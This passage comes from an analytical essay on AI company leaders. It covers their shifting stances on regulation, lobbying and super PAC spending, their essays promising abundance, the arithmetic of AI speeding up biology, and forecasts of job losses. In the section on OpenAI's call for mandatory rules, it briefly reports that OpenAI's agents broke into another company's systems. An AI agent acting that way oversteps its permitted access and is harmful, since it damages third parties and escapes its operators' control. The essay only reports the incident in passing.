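A high threshold like Altman's makes the capture argument much weaker. If the small developer's models fall below the threshold, the developer pays nothing, and the cost falls on challengers that have just crossed it. A challenger with revenue of $400 million would pay 5%, which is a handicap but probably not a fatal one, especially for a company that already spends heavily on chips. But computing gets cheaper, so if the threshold is a fixed amount of computing power, smaller and smaller developers will cross it unless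 someone raises it.

Open-source developers have a different problem. Once the public has downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor how people use it or withdraw it when something goes wrong, so the developer can't comply with a licence that requires either. This matters most to companies such as Meta, which could easily have afforded a licence but built its AI strategy around giving away its Llama models.

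In October 2023, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He feared that if they frightened governments into restricting open models, a few companies would control AI, which he considered the real catastrophe. Two years later David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state legislation that he said was damaging start-ups. LeCun's employer gave its models away and Sacks invests in start-ups, so both men had something to lose from strict licensing.

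AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates automated decision-making and sells no AI models, compared the AI companies with the tobacco industry. That industry provides a precedent for regulatory capture. Philip Morris, the largest US cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration, and its smaller rivals complained that the law's limits on advertising would lock in its lead. But the comparison fits badly in one way, because cigarette makers spent decades denying that their product killed people, while AI executives themselves raise the possibility that theirs could.

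### The lobbying record, 2023 to 2025

If the companies used fear to obtain protective rules, they should have supported such rules when legislators proposed them. Their first big opportunity to do so was the European Union's AI Act. In June 2023, Time magazine reported, based on documents it had obtained, that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials to make the law less demanding. OpenAI didn't want the EU to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high-risk", a category with strict requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight. It argued that GPT-3 wasn't high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways.

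Much of that lobbying took place in 2022, before Altman's testimony. But in May 2023, the same month he asked the Senate to require licences, he said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the Act. Days later, he said the company had no plans to leave.

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 was closer to what Altman had described to the senators. It didn't require a licence, but it applied only to very large models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire auditors and be able to shut the models down. The state could have sued them if their negligence contributed to a catastrophe.

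OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress, not individual states, should regulate frontier models. Anthropic asked for changes, including less power for the state to act before any harm occurred. After legislators adopted many of them, the company told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it wasn't certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have been covered, supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it.

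SB 1047 is the hardest case to explain with the capture argument. The threshold spared small developers, and Google could easily have afforded the audits, so a company that wanted to burden its rivals had little reason to oppose the bill and some reason to support it. But the bill also exposed developers to lawsuits, and that cost grows with the company, because one with more users and more powerful models has more ways to cause a disaster and more money to lose in court. A large company could therefore want licences and still oppose this bill.

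In May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate, where he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) called this "worlds away" from his 2023 appearance. The Washington Post reported that he now thought it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a company could release a powerful model, though in 2023 he had proposed an agency with the power to require such approval.

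Anthropic, by contrast, endorsed SB 53 that year, before it became law. The bill was California's narrower successor to SB 1047. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and its heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. In the invented example, a company just over that threshold would pay 4% of its revenue, while the small developer would pay nothing. It is therefore hard to argue that SB 53 crushes start-ups.

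### Election money in 2025 and 2026

People in the industry also spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections through super PACs, US political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, put the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats and described two opposing networks.

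Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Amodei gave it $1 million himself. Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that none of the money went to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

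The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI safety law. In a Democratic primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to oppose him and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but Stan notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future drew more attention than the groups that favour stronger safeguards, but it spent less. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, which relays CNBC figures, reports that it spent about $34 million in primaries and general elections up to 20 October, while the groups favouring safeguards spent about $39 million. The industry therefore funded both sides. Sacks could cite Anthropic's money as evidence that the company was buying rules, while its defenders could answer that it was mostly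 matching donors who wanted to stop those rules.

The spending is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2023 testimony. Brockman gave his own money, so his donations aren't company policy, but he had co-written the proposal for an international regulator. Three years later he was one of the main funders of a campaign against state AI laws. In September 2026 he backed out of a further $25 million donation, according to a New York Times report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. The following month, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

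### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

OpenAI's official position had already begun to change. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on government review of powerful models before their release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days for the review. According to PPC Land, Trump delayed signing after objections from industry and from Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, and the final order allowed 30 days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google welcomed the signed version, Fortune (2026) reported. The next day OpenAI published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposed a federal framework building on state laws.

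In August OpenAI asked California to add requirements to SB 53. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought preventing a catastrophe might be part of the company's intention, but only part. On 9 September OpenAI asked for binding national rules. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, set out the request in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. The proposed rules included common tests, independent assessment, incident reports and what The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* calls "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment". Depending on who ran them, these gates could come close to the prior approval that Altman had rejected in 2025.

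OpenAI also endorsed four California bills on independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, screening against biological threats and protections for children who use chatbots. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* notes that the company had lobbied against some of them. OpenAI said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities.

Critics close to the White House again accused the companies of seeking rules that would protect their dominance and raise smaller competitors' costs. But OpenAI had asked for rules that would apply only to the handful of companies with the most powerful models and could not be used to restrict open models. If Congress kept those limits, the rules would not impose costs on most of the businesses the critics were worried about.

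OpenAI may have had other reasons for changing its mind. Its agents had broken into another company's systems in July, which made some kind of regulation more likely whether OpenAI wanted it or not. The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents* mentions that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. In at least two cases, OpenAI gave up little by endorsing the bills, because Newsom signed two of the four that same week.

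### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but didn't sign. Amodei had called for slower development earlier that month. Zuckerberg signed the accord, although his company had stayed out of the 2023 statement.

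Each company promised four layers of control:

1. Technical controls that monitor what its models can do, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from both.

Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the government doesn't appoint the auditors and that there is no common method of testing. Each company can therefore choose who examines it and how. A company that breaks its promises risks only embarrassment, whereas under Altman's 2023 proposal an agency could have shut down its frontier work by revoking its licence.

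### Distant rules and near ones

The companies' best reply to the capture charge is that most of them resisted binding rules until 2026, which would be odd if they had been spreading fear in order to get regulation. OpenAI worked to soften the AI Act, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047.

Critics reasonably answer that a company can ask for future rules because it wants to avoid immediate ones. OpenAI proposed a global authority for superintelligence while objecting to duties that the EU was about to impose on existing products. It told California to leave the matter to Congress, where technology bills usually stall. Such a company looks responsible and can keep selling its products while legislators wait for a better law.

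A sincere person could take the same positions. Someone who thinks that only much more powerful models are dangerous would want strict rules for those models and few for GPT-3, and might prefer one federal law to fifty state ones. But that person should want licences more as the models improve. Altman wanted them less in 2025 than in 2023, although the models had become far more capable. By then, a new administration hostile to AI regulation had taken office. OpenAI's record up to 2025 therefore fits the "distant rules" account better than either capture or a steady belief in a capability threshold. Its support for state bills in 2026 fits the threshold belief better, but that support is recent and followed a summer of embarrassing incidents.

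Sacks's charge fits Anthropic in one respect, because the company has supported near-term, binding rules more consistently than OpenAI, Google or Meta. But SB 1047 and SB 53 put their main costs on Anthropic and its largest competitors, and a start-up of the kind Sacks invests in would have been exempt, which weakens his argument. Anthropic did bargain for a weaker SB 1047, so it wasn't indifferent to its own costs, but that isn't evidence that it wanted the bill in order to exclude smaller companies.

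Meta doesn't fit the capture account at all. It stayed out of the extinction statement and opposed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes, and both choices suited a company that released its models for free. Google fits the account only partly, since the head of its AI laboratory signed the statement but the company then opposed the bill. Musk's support for SB 1047 was consistent with his joining calls for a pause in AI development in March 2023, even though the bill would have bound his company xAI.

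The accord mostly supports the view that companies prefer promises to laws. It could also lead to regulatory capture, whatever a licence costs. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to write industry standards, which the government might later turn into law. If it does, six large companies will have drafted the rules their smaller competitors have to follow.

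## Essays that promise abundance: Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Zuckerberg

Promises of abundance help AI executives ask for things like electricity, chips, money and patience, while warnings of catastrophe helped them ask governments for rules. Sam Altman published *The Intelligence Age* in September 2024, sixteen months after he signed the extinction statement, and Dario Amodei published a much longer essay the following month. Demis Hassabis, who also signed the statement, has made similar promises in interviews. Mark Zuckerberg, who didn't sign it, made his in an open letter in 2025.

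### Altman: build more, and adapt

In *The Intelligence Age*, an essay of about a thousand words, Altman wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days". The phrase appeared in the headline of Morris (2024), *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’ away*. The timeframe is vague, since three thousand days from publication would be December 2032 and five thousand would be June 2038. Altman expected achievements that included fixing the climate, founding a space colony and discovering all of physics, as quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon*.

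His main condition was infrastructure. AI would need a lot of energy and chips, and computing power would have to become cheaper, according to heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*. Without enough infrastructure, Altman warned, AI would be "a very limited resource that wars get fought over", which Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) cited as an admission that the new age might have distribution problems. The catastrophe in this abundance essay would thus come from building too little AI, and Altman's remedy is to build more.

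In *An AI Call to Arms*, Siegler, a technology writer, wondered whether Altman had timed the essay to help close a funding round of more than $6 billion. OpenAI announced $6.6 billion in new funding nine days after the essay appeared. Siegler also listed more innocent explanations, such as the recent launch of OpenAI's o1 model. And OpenAI raises money so often that almost any publication date would look suspicious.

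Altman later explicitly linked cures to building more compute. "Maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer", he wrote in a 2025 post quoted in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Aims to Make AI the New Internet*. The same 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors, might instead provide a tutor for every student on earth. Nobody wants to choose between the two, he argued, so "let's go build". He didn't explain why curing cancer should take 10 gigawatts rather than 1 or 1,000. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) presents the commercial side more openly, describing abundance as part of both the company's mission and "the economic engine that drives our business".

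Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity*, his June 2025 essay, offered a more precise timetable:

- 2025 had already brought agents that could do "real cognitive work".
- 2026 would probably bring systems that could "figure out novel insights".
- 2027 might bring robots that could do tasks in the physical world.
- In the 2030s, intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant".

He expected several feedback loops to drive this. AI would speed up AI research, revenue would pay for more data centres, and robots would eventually build more robots and data centres. The cost of intelligence would then fall towards the cost of the electricity it uses. Altman called this "intelligence too cheap to meter", which echoes an unfulfilled promise about electricity made in 1954 by Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission.

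Altman's two conditions were that people first solve the alignment problem, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available so that no person, company or country controls too much of it. He also wrote that abundant intelligence and energy could "theoretically" provide anything else, adding in brackets that this would take good governance. He mostly wanted readers to adapt. He expected "whole classes of jobs going away", but thought the world would get rich enough to consider policies it could never afford before. He also wanted a public conversation to start soon about the limits within which people should be free to use AI.

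In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi thanked Altman for sharing his thinking, then accused him of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when the default is that it won't be. Altman's essay gives this complaint some support. Alignment is the problem behind the extinction statement, and Altman gave it one item in a two-item list. He didn't discuss what anyone should do if superintelligence arrives before alignment is solved.

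### Hassabis and Zuckerberg

Hassabis has written no essay comparable to Altman's and has mostly described his vision in interviews. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) searched for articles, blog posts and book chapters of at least 750 words by leading AI executives and was surprised to find none by Hassabis.

Hassabis told Wired in June 2025 that if everything goes well, AI should lead to an era of "radical abundance", which he thought might begin around 2030. He reasons that AI could help solve what he calls root-node problems, whose solutions make many other problems easier. If AI helped to make fusion power work, for example, cheap energy would make desalination affordable and relieve water shortages. In April 2025 he had told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the end of disease might be within reach in about a decade.

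Hassabis accepts that abundance won't be shared automatically, and he has repeatedly asked for international cooperation on safety. He also has a stronger scientific record than the other three. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists everywhere use it, but it solved one well-defined problem for which they had already collected decades of good data.

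In his letter *Personal Superintelligence*, published on 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that the rest of the decade would probably determine what people use it for. He treated abundance as less important than everyone having a personal superintelligence to help them pursue their own goals, create things and be a better friend. He contrasted this with unnamed others in the industry who, he said, wanted to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on a "dole".

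Zuckerberg promised to be rigorous about the risks and careful about which models Meta would release openly, a noticeable hedge after Meta had released its Llama models for free. He expected people to reach their superintelligence through devices such as glasses that see and hear what the wearer does. Meta sells such glasses, so he needed readers to buy them and give Meta a great deal of access to their lives. Meta also needed its shareholders to be patient. On the day of the letter, it told them that it would spend between $66 billion and $72 billion on capital projects that year.

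### What Amodei promises

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* makes the most detailed case for abundance. He began by explaining why he and Anthropic had said so little about the benefits of AI. One reason was that companies talking about them "can come off like propagandists". He then predicted that AI could defeat most diseases, including most cancers and most mental illness, and perhaps double the human lifespan.

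All of this would happen within 5 to 10 years of the arrival of "powerful AI", which he summarised as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. The forecast is hard to refute because the 5 to 10 years don't begin until people agree that powerful AI exists.

Amodei was much less confident outside medicine. He was hopeful but not sure that AI would bring rapid growth to poor countries, where corruption and weak institutions hinder it. He saw "no strong reason" to believe that AI would favour peace and democracy, since it would also improve propaganda and surveillance. He had no clear answer to how people would earn a living once AI could do nearly everything, and suspected that a universal basic income would be only a small part of the solution.

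Amodei's biggest request was for a coalition of democracies to secure the supply chain for AI, build quickly and keep advanced chips from their adversaries. The coalition would then offer to share the benefits with countries that supported its aims. This plan would benefit Anthropic, an American company that competes with Chinese ones, but someone who simply feared AI in the hands of dictators could also want it. Amodei called AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate".

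In the LessWrong discussion of Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter complained that the word "extinction" appeared nowhere on Amodei's or Anthropic's websites, and thought Amodei had selected whatever would support a positive story about AI. Another replied that Amodei had stated his worries in the first paragraph and told readers he was describing what would happen if everything went right. Amodei did not publish his long essay on the dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*, until January 2026.

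### Two studies of the texts

Two researchers have examined whether these essays share a pattern. Pérez-Urbina looked for what he calls the "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine", an excessive trust in technology's power to solve social problems. He identified 19 influential executives and investors and collected 32 texts. He selected 14 published between 2017 and 2025, two each from the seven people who had written the most. Eight of the 14 are by heads of AI companies or laboratories, and six by venture capitalists.

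He labelled sentences with codes, such as "Utopian Future" for claims that technology will create a much better world and "Progress Driver" for claims that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress. He scored each text by taking its weighted number of pro-doctrine statements per 1,000 words and subtracting the weighted number that went against the doctrine.

The two codes were the most common in the collection and appeared together in 10 of the 14 texts. *The Intelligence Age* scored as strongly in favour of the doctrine. Pérez-Urbina classed *Machines of Loving Grace* as "Benign Techno-Optimism" because Amodei tempered his utopian claims with counterarguments and non-technological solutions. Amodei's 2023 speech on Anthropic's safety policy scored as strongly against the doctrine.

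The 71% is less striking than it sounds because the texts were all about technology's effects on society, so many of them could be expected to mention progress and a better future. There was no comparison group, such as politicians or academics. Pérez-Urbina chose the weights himself, and he describes the scores as rough guides to where closer reading is worthwhile, not as measures of what anyone believes.

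Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared only two texts, *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace*. He read them closely and found four techniques in both:

- The author distances himself from hype or over-optimism, then makes sweeping predictions anyway.
- He presents AI as the next step in history. Altman, for example, goes from the Stone Age through farming and industry to the Intelligence Age.
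- He admits a risk, then quickly absorbs it into the optimistic story.
- He makes his company seem indispensable without mentioning its competitors, revenue or investors.

Altman and Amodei run rival companies and have very different styles, so Barkett argues that the similarity comes at least partly from the position they share. He warns that his method can show how the essays were constructed, but not whether they persuaded readers. It also can't establish the cause of the similarity, because he didn't examine essays by people outside AI companies, such as enthusiastic professors, who might well use the first three techniques too.

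Pérez-Urbina counts Amodei's caveats as real moderation, while Barkett thinks they make the essay more persuasive without narrowing its claims. Barkett is too harsh on Amodei's view of democracy. He reads the phrase "eternal 1991" as projecting permanent victory for liberal democracy, but Amodei had written that such a victory was "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". Barkett has a better case on biology, where he says Amodei presents speculative figures "with the syntax of calculation", and readers can check this by following the argument.

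### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei claims that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. His argument has four steps:

1. AI would do the whole job of a biologist. It would design experiments, run them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invent new methods, as well as analysing data.
2. A small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drives more than half of progress in biology. These are mostly general tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR.
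3. Many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.
4. Nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from these discoveries, so ten times as many of them would mean about ten times as much progress.

Amodei gives several reasons for the third step, which matters most. The same few people often make more than one of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries could have come sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. Successful projects were often small and poorly funded, so lack of money didn't hold them back. And most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many AI researchers could pursue them at once.

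These are sensible reasons to think that more intelligence would help, but they don't support the specific figure of ten. CRISPR looks overdue partly because people know it worked and have forgotten the equally promising ideas that failed. The result also depends more on the fourth step than it appears to. If big discoveries account for half of all progress and the other half continues at its old pace, ten times as many discoveries would make biology advance 5.5 times as fast (half of 10, plus half of 1). A decade would then produce 55 years of progress instead of 100.

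According to Barkett, Amodei also names five things that would hold AI back: the slowness of physical processes, a shortage of useful data, the complexity of some systems, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and studies of people can take decades. Biological data is plentiful but often too messy to isolate a single cause. Human metabolism is so complex that it's hard to change one part predictably. People must obey laws, and they may refuse treatments that work.

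He expects AI to find ways around most of these limits over time, though not around physics. This is why he predicts a tenfold speed-up. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, because a laboratory could run thousands of experiments at once. But he is sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in a single year, because running experiments in parallel does not make each one faster, and researchers need several rounds to learn from their mistakes.

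### The bottleneck calculation

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made an argument in 1967 that is useful here. He pointed out that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate. If AI affects a share *p* of the original time and makes that share *s* times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose that a project takes ten years, and AI makes 80% of the work instantaneous while the remaining 20% is unchanged. The project still takes two years, so it runs five times faster, and no improvement in the AI can make it any faster than that.

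| Share of the time that AI affects | Overall speed-up if that share runs 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if it becomes instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Amodei's tenfold speed-up would therefore require AI to eliminate at least 90% of the time, directly or by shrinking the bottlenecks themselves.

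Drug development is a long way from that. Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated in 2010 how long a successful drug spends in each stage. Their figures add up to about 5.5 years of discovery and laboratory testing, 6.5 years of human trials and 1.5 years of regulatory submission and review, or 13.5 years in total. If AI made the laboratory work instantaneous and changed nothing else, a drug would still take 8 years, so the process would be only 1.7 times faster.

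If trials and review take eight years, only drugs that AI designs in its first two years would reach patients within Amodei's ten-year window.

AI wouldn't eliminate the years of laboratory work either. McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, explains that many of the delays are biophysical rather than computational. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells takes up to a week, and human cells divide about once a day. Scientists often can't predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in a bacterium, so they have to try it. McCarty also quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a project was failing because a chemical had leaked from a rubber gasket. To detect the leak, a robot would have needed to notice an unexpected oily film.

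McCarty nevertheless shares Amodei's goal and thinks people can ease these bottlenecks. The bacterium *E. coli*, a laboratory standard, doubles every 20 minutes, but a species from a salt marsh doubles every 9.4 minutes. The price of making DNA has fallen from about $20 per letter in 2000 to about 10 cents now, although it stopped falling around 2020.

Amodei also has a good reply about the trials. He argues that much of their length comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by only a few months, and measuring such a small benefit reliably takes a huge study. In a standard trial, a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. Regulators also approve very effective drugs faster, and the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 took nine months. Amodei thinks that if AI designs drugs that work very well, each might take about a year from start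 to finish, which would be more than ten times faster than the Eli Lilly estimate.

The bottleneck calculation also applies only to how quickly one drug can get through, not to how many can go through at once. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI raised the success rate from one in ten to one in two, the same number of trials would produce five times as many medicines, even if no trial got shorter. Some readers thought Amodei was too cautious. In the LessWrong discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace*, a commenter asked how anyone could be confident that the bottlenecks can't be avoided, when AI would put more thought into each one than civilisation has ever put into any topic.

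These replies work best for diseases where researchers can quickly see whether a treatment has helped. COVID vaccine trials were fast partly because so many volunteers were catching the virus, and governments had paid for much of the work in advance. Researchers testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's have to wait for some untreated participants to develop the disease, however good the drug is. They can avoid the wait only if they find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the disease. Amodei recognises this problem in a footnote about doubling the human lifespan, where he writes that scientists might achieve it within the 5 to 10 years and not know it yet.

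By this calculation, his forecast depends heavily on his claim about trials. It is at least arithmetically possible if trials shrink to about a year for most diseases. Otherwise, AI could still produce many promising drugs within the decade, but most of them would reach patients later.

### The results so far

Mathematics should be the easiest place to find early evidence of abundance, because mathematicians don't have to wait for slow experiments, such as growing cells. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model that it hadn't released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, they include a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution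 of prime numbers, and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous unsolved problem in geometry.

OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Even with a Lean proof, a person has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper and judge whether the result is interesting. Reading 722 manuscripts takes a long time, so the bottleneck in mathematics may move from finding proofs to understanding them.

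If a good share of the manuscripts hold up, Altman was right that 2026 would bring systems capable of novel insights. That would be impressive, since he predicted it publicly more than a year ahead. But mathematics has hardly any of the physical limits that Amodei lists, so success there is weak evidence that AI will speed up medicine by a similar amount.

The evidence from biology is more contested. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported that, according to Anthropic, Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, a set of proteins that drive chemical reactions. The New York Times then asked, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, how much of the credit belonged to Claude. A group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

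The dispute matters for more than etiquette because it affects whether the discovery suggests that AI can get around the bottleneck. It would suggest this only if Claude worked out the discovery from public data, which would be something like the work of Amodei's virtual biologist. If Claude relied on the Copenhagen group's findings, it could still have been very useful, but it contributed to a project in which people had already done years of slow laboratory work.

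Hassabis's own drug company, Isomorphic Labs, is a more direct test. It grew out of Google DeepMind in 2021 to design medicines with AI. In January 2025 Hassabis hoped to have its first drugs in human trials by the end of that year, and a year later he had moved the target to the end of 2026. Such delays are common in the drug industry, but this one happened while AI models were improving very quickly.

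## Job losses and shared wealth: Amodei, Musk and OpenAI

AI executives present mass job loss sometimes as a catastrophe and sometimes as part of the abundance to come. Dario Amodei did both at once in May 2025, when he told Axios about a possible future in which AI cures cancer and the economy grows by 10% a year, "and 20% of people don't have jobs".

Suppose an employer pays a worker $80,000 a year, and an AI system can do the same job for $10,000. If the employer switches, the worker loses $80,000, the employer saves $70,000 and the AI company earns $10,000. Output hasn't fallen, so a government could in principle tax the employer's savings and give the worker most of the old salary without the worker having to work. A forecast that AI will replace workers is therefore a threat to workers, a sales pitch to employers and, if someone redistributes the money, a promise of leisure.

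### The forecasts

Amodei warned in the Axios interview that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. The US labour force is about 170 million people and the unemployment rate was 4.2% in June 2026, so unemployment at that level would mean roughly 10 to 27 million more people out of work. He said the producers of the technology have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming".

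Amodei had spent that day on stage promoting Claude's ability to write code. He acknowledged the contradiction and argued that workers would be slightly better off if someone had warned them. But employers who read the interview also learned that AI might soon replace a lot of expensive staff. Two days later, Axios' *Ready or not, AI is starting to replace people* (2025) described chief executives who were acting on such forecasts before the technology was ready. These executives will have fired people unnecessarily if the forecasts are wrong.

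Layoff announcements are poor evidence of what AI can do. Sam Altman said in March 2026 that almost every company that lays people off blames AI, "whether or not it really is about AI", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*. Altman still expected a "painful adjustment" over the next few years. He said the balance of power between labour and capital changes if people can't outwork a computer chip, and he doubted anyone knew what to do about it.

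Amodei repeated his forecast in January 2026, at Davos and in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He again gave it one to five years, which moved the latest date from May 2030 to January 2031. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recalled Amodei's earlier prediction that AI would soon write up to 90% of software code. This proved largely true at Anthropic, but the share at most other businesses was about 20% to 40%. Amodei may be making the same mistake about jobs if he assumes that other employers will adopt AI as fast as Anthropic does.

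Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, gave a much shorter timeline. In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest. Because a job usually combines many tasks, his forecast could come true without half of all office workers losing their jobs.

By May 2026 Amodei sounded more optimistic. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an Anthropic event about financial services, where Amodei shared the stage with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. Amodei cited the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal, because they found new uses for the cheaper power. He argued that if AI does 90% of a job, people will spend all their time on the remaining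 10% and become ten times as productive.

That saves jobs only if demand grows enough. If each lawyer can handle ten times as many cases but clients bring only three times as many, 70% of the lawyers are surplus. Amodei added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "big disruption". That speed would leave little time for new demand to appear.

Lichtenberg suggested that Amodei had either changed his mind or found the "bloodbath" talk too politically damaging. Neither explanation accounts for Amodei's statements in June, when he said that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

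### The employment data so far

Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, published a much calmer assessment in July. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, quotes him as saying that "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market", at least so far. McCrory found that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among workers in less exposed jobs. He also found no occupation in the Labor Department's catalogue in which Claude handles every task, and he didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

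Young people have fared worse. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported a 13% relative decline in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. In their August 2026 update, they put the young workers' employment 19% below that of their peers. Some of the young workers may have found other work or gone back to university, so this doesn't mean that 19% of them are unemployed.

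McCrory's result is compatible with the gap among young workers, partly because the US government assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A graduate who has never had a job has no occupation, so a comparison of unemployment by occupation leaves that person out. Axios had described employers who first stop opening new positions and later replace existing workers, and McCrory's comparison would be slow to detect the first stage. He also noted that hiring of young workers in highly exposed jobs had softened over the past year.

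Remote work, rather than AI, may explain the gap. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are done at a computer, so people can do them from home, where beginners are harder to train. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais studied software engineers at a large company and found that engineers, especially junior ones, received more feedback on their code when they sat near their teammates. A company whose experienced staff work from home might reasonably prefer to hire people who already know the job.

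Researchers could separate the two explanations by looking at jobs that people can do from home but AI does badly. If remote work is the main cause, young people should be faring worse in those jobs too. Timing would also help, because remote work spread in 2020 and ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. But both causes could be contributing, since a company that struggles to train beginners remotely has more reason to try AI instead.

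Amodei's prediction could still come true. Its deadline is years away, and the weakness is among the young workers he was most worried about. But a 19% gap in the most exposed occupations is far smaller than the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, and overall unemployment was far below 10%.

### Amodei's tax and the founders' pledge

Executives who expect their products to put millions out of work can show they take the problem seriously by offering to pay for it. In 2025 Amodei suggested a "token tax", under which AI companies would give the government perhaps 3% of the revenue from their models to redistribute. He said this was not in his economic interest.

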